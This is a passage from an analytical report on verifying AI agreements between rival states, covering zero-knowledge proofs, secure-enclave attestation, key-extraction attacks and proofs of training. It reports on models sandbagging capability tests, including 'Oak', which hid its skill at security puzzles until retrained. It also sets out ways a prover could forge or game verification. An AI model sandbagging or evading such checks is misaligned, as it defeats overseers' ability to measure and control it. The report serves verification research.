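The target network also has to be part of the test. A proof can show that the model wrote a certain command, but not that the network responded as the prover says it did. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee. The verifier could solve this by running the target network and observing whether the attack succeeds. The model would send commands, the network would reply, and the prover would later prove that the committed model had written every command.

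Both sides would give up some secrecy under this arrangement. The verifier would see how the prover's model attacks, and the prover would see any flaws the verifier had built into the network. In zkLLMPoT, too, the trainer sees all the questions, so the verifier needs new ones for the next inspection. The auditor also knows the model's architecture, which Allen and colleagues observe that many current systems reveal. The architecture can be hidden, but the proofs then require more computation.

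A correct proof of a low score also doesn't rule out sandbagging. Even without knowing the exact questions, the prover can train its model to fail anything that resembles an attack task, so committing to the weights before the questions arrive doesn't help. The verifier would want a score after retraining, and the prover would then have to prove the training steps as well, which would take much more computation.

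The proof also doesn't rule out that the state is running a stronger model than the one it committed to. If the architecture is public, an inspector might become suspicious when a country with enormous data centres submits a model with only 1 billion parameters. But a cheating state would more likely submit last year's best model, which would look plausible.

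## Run the test in a secure enclave and judge the hardware

Nobody can yet produce a zero-knowledge proof for a long attack in which a model uses tools. A secure enclave could run the whole attack at close to normal speed, but the rival would have to trust a chip as well as mathematics.

Recent enclaves can hold an entire virtual machine with its own operating system, so in principle the verifier's target network could run inside one, alongside the prover's model. The model could then attack the network without the prover learning which flaws the verifier built in or the verifier learning how the model attacks.

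### How remote attestation works

Before the test, both states read the test program's source code, compile it themselves and compute the hash of the result. They will later expect the chip to report this hash.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes what happens next. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and adds that hash to a running record called the measurement:

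new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next piece of software)

Changing any piece of software, or the order in which the pieces load, changes the final measurement. Software that loads later can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value.

The enclave then generates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave has the private key needed to read it. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the public key and a random number that the verifier chose.

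The verifier checks that the signature is valid, that the manufacturer certified the key that made it, and that the measurement matches the expected hash. It also checks that the report contains the verifier's own random number, because otherwise the prover could send an old report. It then checks the version of the chip's built-in software, since Gloria Z recommends treating a version as insecure as soon as someone finds and fixes a flaw in it.

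Both sides wait until then to send their secrets. The prover encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the verifier does the same with the questions. The signed report must include the enclave's public key, because otherwise whoever runs the machine could substitute their own key and read everything.

A graphics processor (GPU) needs its own report. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private key that the company fuses into each GPU during manufacture. An NVIDIA service checks the GPU's report together with the main processor's. The model's owner releases the decryption key for the weights only after both reports pass.

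A valid report can still leave gaps, because the measurement covers only what the designers told the machine to hash. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which drew attention to settings that change how a program behaves but don't appear in the measurement. The hash of the weights can have a similar gap. For example, if it doesn't cover the order of the numbers, two different models could share a hash. A covert adversary might prefer to exploit a gap like this rather than break the chip, because it could call the gap a mistake if the verifier found it.

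### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) adapted this procedure to test models. Their design has three steps: preparation, audit and inference.

Enclaves often have little memory, so the model may have to be quantized, which means storing its weights less precisely to save space. In this optional preparation step, the enclave quantizes the model itself, then signs a statement that the smaller model came from the original.

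In the audit step, the enclave receives the encrypted model from the developer and the encrypted test from the auditor. It runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public log.

In the inference step, an enclave runs the model for users. It loads a model only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the user's prompt, the model and the audit result. This does not establish whether a state runs its models this way outside the test.

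The signed audit result binds the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and to the measurement of the software that ran them. The prover therefore can't swap the model, and neither side can change the questions later. Because the agreed program controls the test, the prover can't cut the model's answers short or retry a single task until the model fails, as it could with some zero-knowledge systems.

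It might still try to rerun the whole test. Suppose the limit is 30% and the model's true success rate is 32%. On 400 tasks, it could score 30% or lower in up to about one run in five, so ten secret runs could give it almost a 90% chance of at least one passing score. The verifier can prevent this by encrypting the questions for one enclave and accepting only the result of that run. The enclave must also reject a second copy of the same message. Schnabl and colleagues leave this kind of protection out of their description but note that a real system would need it.

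The design assumes that the auditor can show its test program to a regulator. Rival states have no regulator they both trust, so they should probably make the program public and keep only the questions secret. The prover could then confirm that the program releases only one score. A score out of 400 has 401 possible values, so it can carry at most about 9 bits, far too little to leak a model's weights.

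Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They gave the prototype 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared its results with those of the same model on ordinary hardware. The accuracy figures are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
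|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, quantized | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, quantized | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, quantized | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, not quantized | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. Almost all the rest of the gap came from running without a GPU. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token as the four-core machine, because it needed a larger server, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to the GPU.

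Speed was the larger problem for a serious test. The prototype would take about 500 days to run the 400 long attack tasks from the previous section, which total 80 million tokens.

The enclave probably didn't reduce accuracy either, since the quantized model did about as well without it. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the drop from 58.9% to lower precision and a limit on how much text the model could take in. A score that is 7.5 points too low is a nuisance for a company showing off its model, but it would help a prover who has to show that a model's attack ability is under a limit. The two states should therefore test the model at full precision, or allow its owner to run only the quantized version.

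### Larger models, and retraining inside the enclave

A chip can sign a statement that a file with a certain hash was used as the test, but it can't verify that both sides agreed on that file. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) therefore relies on two sources of trust: the chip maker, which vouches for the key that signs the computation, and outside certifiers, who vouch for facts a chip can't measure, such as where a dataset came from. Under the cyber-attack agreement, the verifier's own commitment to its questions would replace some of this outside certification.

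*Laminator* worked with small models that fitted inside an older kind of Intel enclave. Some of the same researchers extended it to language models in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which combines Intel TDX, which seals off a whole virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The signed report covers both processors, the inputs, the outputs and the operation that connects them.

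A large dataset may not fit in the enclave's protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, and training software reads its records in random order. If the enclave hashed the dataset only once, at the start, the machine's owner could change a record afterwards. PAL*M instead hashes each record as the enclave reads it.

An ordinary running hash gives a different result for every reading order, so PAL*M multiplies the records' hashes together. Suppose three records have hashes of 3, 5 and 7, and the numbers wrap around at 101. Then 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, which wraps to 4, and reading the records in any other order also gives 4. Replacing the second record with one whose hash is 6 gives 126, which wraps to 25. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so swapping two records' positions changes the result. PAL*M wraps at a prime with 2,048 binary digits.

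Chantasantitam and colleagues measured how much time this added. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Operation | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, examples in protected memory | 268.3 minutes | 268.8 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, examples on disk | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes |
| MMLU test, questions in protected memory | 7.7 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| MMLU test, questions on disk | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
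| Conversation test of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| One prompt | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |

The single prompt took three times as long because hashing the model's 15 gigabytes of weights took about 27 seconds. In a long test, the weights need to be hashed only once. PAL*M added more time to work that requires little computation per record. Computing simple statistics on a large collection of books from disk took 577 minutes instead of 332. The comparison leaves out any slowdown from Intel's and NVIDIA's own protection, because the runs without PAL*M also ran inside a sealed virtual machine.

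For a verifier worried about sandbagging, the most useful part is the report on fine-tuning. It identifies the original model, the training examples, the settings and the retrained model. A second report identifies the model that took the test and its score. If the retrained model's hash is the same in both reports, the verifier knows that the score came from the model after the agreed retraining. Neither side has to reveal its secrets, including the verifier's training examples. Oak, the model that hid its skill at security puzzles, showed that skill after this kind of retraining.

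Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways an attacker could defeat a protocol. In this check, the protocol met their security goals, assuming that the chips work as designed and that nobody physically attacks them.

### More than one GPU

The PAL*M prototype used one GPU, which is too few for the largest models. Schnabl and colleagues described the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation in 2025, as did Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* in April 2026. That limitation no longer applies to NVIDIA's hardware.

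NVIDIA's older H100 and H200 have a mode that protects eight GPUs inside one virtual machine but leaves the fast links between them unencrypted. This might satisfy a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but it would be less suitable for a prover whose rival might tap the links. On the newer B200 and B300, NVIDIA supports up to eight GPUs with encrypted links.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this protection slows down a machine with eight B200s. They ran each job with the protection on and off and changed nothing else. On a model with 229 billion parameters, protection reduced output by about 3% with eight GPUs and 1.5% with four. With eight GPUs, the loss rose to 14% when the answers shrank from 2,048 tokens to 256 and the prompts stayed the same length. Most of the delay comes from the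 GPUs exchanging encrypted data while they read the prompt, so it takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Training on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer in the recommended settings. When the software was badly configured, the loss was 30% to 40%.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but NVIDIA's own tests on the B300 showed a similar range of losses, from 1.0% to 7.5%. Neither set of tests covered whether the protection was secure.

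At these speeds, the long attack test becomes practical. The 229-billion-parameter model produced about 1,160 to 2,500 tokens a second in protected mode, depending on the length of the text. At that rate, 80 million tokens would take roughly 9 to 19 hours, compared with at least eight days for FlashProve's proofs on one GPU. Eight B200s also have room for DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, which would take up 671 of about 1,460 usable gigabytes of memory at one byte each.

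Connecting several protected machines is harder. Asad and Grunseid explain that NVIDIA's protected mode blocks the usual direct path between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to take a slower route through the main processors. They didn't measure the slowdown. A verifier could therefore plausibly fine-tune a large model on one machine, but a full training run across thousands of GPUs would be harder.

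NVIDIA's next system may raise the limit. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced at the CES 2026 trade show, encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in a single rack. A version built for running models entered full production in August, according to *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026).

### When the prover owns the machine

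Chip makers designed enclaves mainly for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and worry that the company's software or another customer might read their data. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the aim as protecting virtual machines and GPUs even from an attacker with full control of the system's software. A state that tests its own model on its own premises also controls the building, the power supply and the machine.

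In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company used physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys and produce valid attestations. Someone with such a key can sign a report that a model scored 12% when it scored 70%, or when no test took place, and the signature would pass every mathematical check.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 among the platforms the research covered. The PAL*M prototype and Asad and Grunseid's test machine both used processors from these families.

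Intel's position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud service, where locked cages and cameras can keep a dishonest employee away from the machines. Under a treaty, the prover would own the cages and cameras. Gloria Z considers key extraction a relatively easy attack for a state with that control.

The easier a signature is to forge, the weaker it is as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prover with a genuine low score can always supply a valid signature, and that a prover without one can forge it 90% of the time. A verifier who started at even odds should be only 53% confident that the score is genuine after seeing a valid signature. If guards reduced the forgery rate to 5%, the verifier could be 95% confident.

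Someone who can break into an enclave may be able to read its contents as well as commit forgery. If the machine is in the prover's country, the prover could read the verifier's questions and train its next model to fail them. Hosting the machine in the verifier's country would instead put the prover's weights at risk. The weights are worth more than the questions and can't be replaced, so the prover would probably insist on keeping the machine in its own country.

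Other attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Software running beside an enclave can sometimes infer the enclave's secrets from side effects such as timing. Gloria Z mentions Spectre and Foreshadow, which exploited the way processors predict what a program will do next, and Plundervolt, which caused errors by changing the processor's voltage. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws, and a verifier can reject reports from machines without the fix, but this doesn't protect against a flaw that only the prover's intelligence service knows about.

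### Trusting the chip maker

Even an enclave that nobody can break into is only as trustworthy as the company that made it. Gloria Z explains that anyone with a chip's secret key, or the power to certify new keys, could in principle sign a report for any program without having the chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, whose protected processors appear in most of this work, are all American.

If the US were the prover, a Chinese verifier would fear that Washington could make a chip manufacturer certify a false key. If China were the prover, an American verifier would have less reason to doubt the signature, but China would be putting the weights of its best model into an American chip and would fear that the chip had a hidden way to copy them.

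Checking a report can also depend on the manufacturer. The PAL*M prototype uses NVIDIA's online service to check the GPU's report, and the verifier gets the expected values for the chips from Intel and NVIDIA. A Chinese inspector using this setup would be relying on American companies to vouch for their own hardware.

An inspector can't establish that a chip is trustworthy by examining it. Gloria Z notes that the design, supply chain and manufacture of chips are largely hidden from their users. Admitting an auditor to the factory would help, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. The cryptography built into a chip can also become outdated. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners may have to replace the hardware if one of its cryptographic methods becomes unsafe.

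### Guards, several vendors or new chips

The quickest remedy is to stop the prover from touching the machine unobserved. Ansari considers physical inspection possible today, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor many sites continuously. Neither problem matters much for a test that lasts a few days on one machine. Inspectors from both states could lock the machine in a room, watch it day and night, and let nothing out except the score.

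The two states would also need to trust the machine that went into the room. They could buy 100 identical servers, dismantle 20 chosen at random and run the test on one of the others. If someone had tampered with 10 of the 100, and dismantling a server would reveal the tampering, inspectors would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one compromised server. But if the manufacturer had put the same backdoor into every chip, inspectors would have no clean chip to compare the others with.

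With this much guarding, most of the assurance would come from the inspectors rather than the signature. The enclave would still be useful because its encrypted memory would make it harder for either side's inspectors to copy the other's secrets, which they might try to do. The guards would also reduce the danger from a dishonest chip maker. A signature forged elsewhere would be useless if the verifier's inspectors had watched the machine produce the score. If a backdoor copied the weights, the copy could not leave the room as long as the room had no outside connection and both sides destroyed the hardware afterwards.

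Under these conditions, the verifier could even supply the chips. It would have good reason to believe a low score from its own hardware, and the prover could accept this because the hardware would never leave the room. The prover's remaining risk is that the verifier might rig its chips to report a score over the limit, so the prover would want to run the same test on chips it chose itself.

Schnabl and colleagues similarly propose running every step separately on enclaves from several vendors, so each party can rely on the signature it trusts most. But they point out that this weakens secrecy, because a single broken enclave can leak the model and the questions.

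Suppose each of three kinds of enclave has a 10% chance of being broken, and the chances are independent. There would be only a 0.1% chance that all three were broken, so a false score would be very unlikely to get three valid signatures. But there would be a 27% chance that at least one was broken and leaked its contents. Independence is an optimistic assumption when the vendors are all in the same country, or when a physical attack on one type of chip can be adapted to another.

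A slower remedy is to build chips for this purpose, as in flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a proposed design that Ansari reviews. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, which would monitor the instructions and data going in and out. The guarantee processor could sign statements about what the AI chip had done, including how much computing it had performed and which data it had used. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable itself.

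The designers recommend building the guarantee processor from open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that engineers in any country could look for backdoors. Gloria Z also favors open hardware, and notes that some commercial products already contain security chips with open designs. But an open design doesn't show that a factory followed it, so each state would still want to take finished chips apart and compare them with the published plans. Open designs also don't settle who creates and certifies the secret keys. Gloria Z suggests sharing that job among several parties, or deriving each chip's identity from tiny physical differences that arise during manufacture.

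No working FlexHEG exists. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say that strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such governance features, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the world's chips to have them. If work started now, widespread use would come between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. A test site needs only a few machines, so it could skip most of the wait for widespread use and might have suitable chips between 2028 and 2030. These estimates are too rough to base a negotiating timetable on, especially since some of the experts consulted by the UN Board thought hardware checks between states would never work.

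Ansari argues that these devices should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras do, but don't have to be impossible to break into. That should be enough to deter a covert adversary, because a state that opened the case would have to explain a broken seal or a dead chip at the next inspection.

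## Prove how the model was trained

An enclave can sign a record of fine-tuning on one machine, but the original training of a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs and several months, far too much to do in a guarded room. The verifier may still want evidence about that training, because the agreement could contain rules that can't be checked by testing the finished model.

The two states might cap a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They might also ban some training data, such as working exploit code or records of real break-ins, or some procedures, such as letting a model practise on simulated networks or training it to fail tests. When a state submits a model for testing, the verifier may want proof that the model was derived from the large one the state declared, since the state could have trained a weaker one just for the test.

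*ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models built from decision trees, clearly defines a zero-knowledge proof of training. The prover commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that a stated training algorithm, run on that dataset, produces that model. Some systems with "proof of training" in their name prove less. Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT proves only that the committed weights reach a stated score, so a state could pass with a stolen model.

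### Replaying parts of a run

Training repeats one kind of step many thousands of times. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of text, works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights slightly.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A verifier repeats the training between some of these checkpoints and compares the results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says this takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance. The verifier also has to see the weights and the data. And because GPUs can round the same sums differently from one run to the next, the verifier has to accept results that differ slightly, which leaves some room for cheating. *Verifying International Agreements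 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool such replays as an unsolved problem.

In 2023, Shavit proposed a way to check training runs under an agreement between states. AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in their memory, and inspectors would check whether the owner's account of its training could explain the fingerprints. Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added a check on the data. A language model does unusually well on text for a while after seeing it, so a verifier can use checkpoints saved during training to estimate whether the model was trained on the declared data in the declared order. But Liu and Sharma explain in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that this method often misses undeclared data, because the declared data leaves the same traces when the trainer adds more.

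Liu and Sharma's own system logs every training step. It uses fixed random multipliers to combine the weights into a much smaller set of numbers, and puts a hash of the result in a signed record. It also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that they followed the declared procedure. If a trainer cheated in 100 steps, there would be about a 37% chance that none of them would be repeated. With 500 steps, the chance would be less than 1%. On models with up to 2 billion parameters, the system lengthened training by at most 19%. A verifier can also ask whether a particular text was in the training data.

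Liu and Sharma designed the system mainly for researchers who want to trust each other's papers. The fast version assumes that the trainer can't forge the output of a scrambled program running on the trainer's own computer, but a state's intelligence service could probably reverse-engineer such a program. *OVIG* (2026) relies on a committee with an honest majority, and doesn't keep the data private when a dispute leads to a replay. Rival states would struggle to agree on the committee and probably wouldn't accept the disclosure.

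### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof needs no committee and hides the data. According to Liu and Sharma, *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for deep learning, which took less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters. Kaizen (2024) combines the proofs of all the steps so far into one, so the verifier checks a single short proof however long the training lasts. According to the lecture slides *ai auditing*, checking Kaizen's proof for VGG-11, a small image-recognition model, took 0.13 seconds, but proving one step on a batch of 16 images took 882 seconds. At that rate, proving a million steps would take about 28 years.

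*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that a finished model is close to the best possible fit to the committed data, without proving each training step. This suits simple statistical models that have a single best fit, which large language models lack. It also wouldn't show a verifier which training procedure the prover followed.

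Fine-tuning is easier to prove because LoRA, the most common low-compute method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The proof must still account for every intermediate number. Xia and colleagues report that one step on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on a GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. Their system, VeriLoRA, takes two to four minutes to prove a step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself.

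*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how to prove that a model was fine-tuned from a declared model. The trainer commits to the starting weights and the training examples. The proof of each training step includes hashes of the model before and after the step. The "after" hash of one step must match the "before" hash of the next, so the proofs form a chain from the declared model to the final one.

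Proofs like these could cover the retraining test for sandbagging. At four minutes a step, proving 500 steps of retraining would take about 33 hours on one GPU, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust a chip's signature. But the models covered by the agreement are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and the verifier still wouldn't know how the prover trained the original model.

### A design for frontier models

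In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a design for proving how a large model was originally trained. Nobody has built the whole system.

Before training, the prover publishes a hash that covers its data, its starting weights and a specification of every operation in a training step. The prover puts the data and weights into Merkle trees by hashing each piece, then hashing the results in pairs until a single value is left. It can later prove that a piece belongs to a tree by supplying one hash from each level, or about 30 hashes for a billion pieces. The published hash stops the prover from changing its account afterwards, for instance by substituting a cleaner dataset.

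The prover could still commit to a procedure it doesn't intend to run. To prevent this, the verifier picks random examples from the committed data, and the prover has to run one training step on them and prove that it followed the specification. The prover can't prepare a fake result because it commits before learning which examples the verifier will pick.

During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. Each step's hashes go into a chain in which every entry depends on the one before. The chain stops the prover from inventing results when the verifier later asks about a particular step.

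All these records come from the prover, which could write a consistent set for a run that never took place. The design therefore adds a network tap, a device the verifier owns and attaches to the cables between machines. The tap hashes passing data, and the prover's records have to match those hashes. A cheaper version uses network cards with signed software, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it weaker against a well-resourced adversary, who might tamper with the software or the supply chain.

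The verifier randomly chooses which training steps to examine. It commits to the random number that determines the choice before training starts, and reveals the number only after it has signed the end of the prover's record. A prover who knew the choice earlier could cheat in all the other steps. The prover also has to keep the data it needs to answer the verifier's checks. At this scale, the weights after one step take up about 810 gigabytes, so the prover would probably store only the latest hundred or so sets of weights. The verifier would therefore have to close and check the record in sections.

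To answer a challenge, the prover reruns the chosen step and proves that the results match the hashes. Earlier systems prove a version of the computation that uses whole numbers, so a prover could give a valid proof of arithmetic its GPUs never performed. The June design proves the arithmetic the GPUs do perform, including the rounding.

When a machine rounds, the order of additions can change the result. If it keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The quick check for matrix products of whole numbers reorders the additions, so it would reject correct results when the machine rounds. The prover instead proves randomly chosen entries of each matrix one at a time. If it proves 4,605 entries per matrix, a matrix with 1% of its entries false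 has about one chance in 10²⁰ of passing. If only one entry in 10,000 is false, the chance of passing is 63%.

The verifier sees only a hash of the specification, so the architecture stays secret apart from the number of layers and the model's rough size. Each proof can also include a running total of compute, and no valid proof exists once the total passes the agreed cap. The table shows how the design would expose a prover that used more compute than it declared.

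| How the prover hides compute | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Trains a wider model | Starting weights that don't fit the declared layout |
| Trains a model with more layers | Extra network traffic, and results that don't match the declared last layer |
| Uses ten times the declared data | 2 random checks of the training inputs, with 99% probability |
| Uses twice the declared data | 7 such checks |
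| Uses 10% more data than declared | 49 such checks |
| Runs extra steps | More exchanges between machines than the record accounts for |

### What sampling saves and what it misses

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their cost estimates on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, and assume that training it costs $100 million. They expect their design to add 2% to 10% to that cost, mostly from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. This is the only part of the increase they measured. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the fixed order slowed training by 1.6% when the texts were 2,048 tokens long and by 8.2% when they were 8,192.

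They contrast this with an earlier estimate they attribute to Baker and colleagues, that a zero-knowledge proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Most of the difference comes from sampling. Proving every multiplication in one step would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, the small equations a proof system checks. Proving only the sampled entries would take about 2.6 × 10¹³, which 1,024 GPUs could prove in seven hours for about $14,000.

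Fully proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the price of the training. The verifier would therefore ask for full proofs of only about 10 steps, along with some 10,600 smaller checks on single operations or groups of layers, for a total of about $326,000. Checking only that the run stayed under a compute cap could cost as little as $15,000 to $25,000, because extra compute is hard to hide.

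But checking only a sample of the steps establishes less than checking them all. If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier examines 1,000 steps, the prover has about one chance in 23,000 of going unnoticed. If only one of 100,000 steps is false, the verifier has a 1% chance of picking it. Those odds should deter a covert adversary from large-scale cheating, such as secretly doubling the training data, but they are much less reassuring if a small change is enough. Liu and Sharma cite research that found that the number of documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stays nearly constant as models grow. A prover might fit that many into a few steps.

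Chips sometimes get a result wrong without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a training run of this size. These errors could make an honest prover fail a check, and nobody yet has a reliable way to distinguish that from a dishonest prover falsely blaming a failed check on a hardware fault.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, by around mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for specialised chips. They list thirteen open problems. The riskiest concerns the backward part of each training step, which calculates the weight changes. Nobody has proved this part for a full language model in the GPUs' own arithmetic, and a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. Researchers also need a reliable way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the prover's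 records, because networking software can split the same data in different ways.

A co-author of the design says in a Manifund funding request, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, that the most likely failure is finding only methods that are secure but cost too much, or affordable but possible for attackers to defeat. The 36 months therefore seem optimistic to me, especially as the work depends on progress in several fields at once.

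The two states could also keep the sampling but drop the zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats such proofs as a "tentative plan B". Plan A is to check the sampled records on computers with no outside connection. This could be ready sooner, but the prover would have to put its weights and data on those computers, which both sides would have to guard.

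### What the design leaves out

The design proves what the prover did with its starting weights but not where those weights came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that to a later version. A prover could therefore declare a model it had already trained as the starting point and report only the compute it used afterwards. The two states could prevent this by generating the starting weights from a random number they choose together.

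The data is harder to check. A prover can commit to a dataset full of exploit code, train on it exactly as declared and pass every check on the computation. Under the design, the prover would run a public classifier on random samples of the data and prove that it flags no more than an agreed share. That could expose a large collection of forbidden material but would probably miss a small one. If 250 documents out of 10 billion were forbidden, a sample of 100,000 would have only a 0.25% chance of including any of them. Searching for a particular text, as Liu and Sharma's system allows, wouldn't find a reworded copy.

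The design also covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixture-of-experts models, which choose the experts for each token as they run, so the specification can't list the exact operations in advance. The design doesn't cover training across several data centres, where different organisations may control parts of the network. The taps miss traffic between GPUs in the same machine, so there is no independent record of some of the computation.

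The most serious omission is reinforcement learning. Developers give a model a task, let it make many attempts, and adjust its weights to make the successful ones more likely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe that the initial training on text still uses the most compute, but they accept that frontier abilities increasingly depend on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to teach a model to work through long problems, use tools and recover from mistakes, all of which it needs to break into a network. A state could prove every step of the initial training and then let the model practise on simulated networks for a month. The record would be genuine, but the verifier would learn almost nothing from it about how well the model can break into networks.

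Reinforcement learning is difficult to add because the model produces its own training material. The prover can't commit to that material in advance, since it depends on random choices and on weights that keep changing. Instead, the prover would have to commit to the source of the random choices and to the program that scored the model's attempts, and prove that the model at that stage produced the recorded attempts. If the scoring program were a trained model, the verifier would need its training record too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed program can judge the answers. Training in cyber-attack can also have a clear test of success, but the prover would need to account for every reply from the simulated network.

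The two states could instead ban reinforcement learning and have each prover show that its declared run contained none. But they would be unlikely to accept this ban, because their best models depend on reinforcement learning for much besides cyber-attack.

### From training history to ability

Governments already use compute as a rough guide to what a model can do. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible systemic risk if its training used more than about 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that both relied on developers' own reports. A proof of compute would remove the need to trust those reports, but the thresholds themselves become less meaningful over time.

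Baker and colleagues explain that violations get easier as chips improve and training methods become more efficient, so a fixed compute cap can't hold back an ability indefinitely. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁵ operations would allow a model as capable as one that originally needed 2.7 × 10²⁶.

A prover could also understate the compute behind a small model by training it on answers from a much larger one, because the larger model's training wouldn't appear in the small model's record. The agreement would have to count that training too, or at least require the prover to declare where the answers came from.

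Baker and colleagues suggest using such limits to oversee models near the frontier, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. A cap that slows a rival for two years could be worth having for that reason, but it would be a poor substitute for a limit on attack ability.

Even a complete and accurate record can't establish what the model has learned, because nobody can reliably predict from the data and procedure which tasks a finished model will complete. A company might train a model to find and fix faults in the company's own software, using no examples of attacks, and end up with a model that can exploit the same faults in someone else's, even though the company followed its declared procedure exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state that their proofs concern whether the prover followed the procedure, not how well the resulting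 model performs.

The verifier therefore still needs to test the finished model, but a training record can make the test more informative. The last hash in the record identifies the finished weights, so the verifier can confirm that it is testing the model the record describes. If the prover also discloses that it trained the model on network-security tasks, the verifier knows which abilities to try to bring out by retraining. This makes it less likely to choose the wrong kind of task, as the blue team did with Oak.

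If a model scores high on a test but has a modest training record, the score should count for more, because the model has demonstrated the ability. A low score after an enormous training run is harder to interpret. It may be a sign of sandbagging or poor testing, but the prover may also have wasted its compute, so the score would justify more retraining but not an accusation.

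## Check that the tested model and its safeguards are what is running

A state could pass every inspection with one model and then use another. It could also keep the certified model but switch off the filter that blocks attack requests, or give the model tools it didn't have during the test. The verifier therefore needs evidence about the system in daily use, including the requests the prover would most like to hide.

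### The model in service may be a different one

Customers of AI services already face this problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes for an advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a lower-precision copy, a fine-tuned version, or a model from another family.

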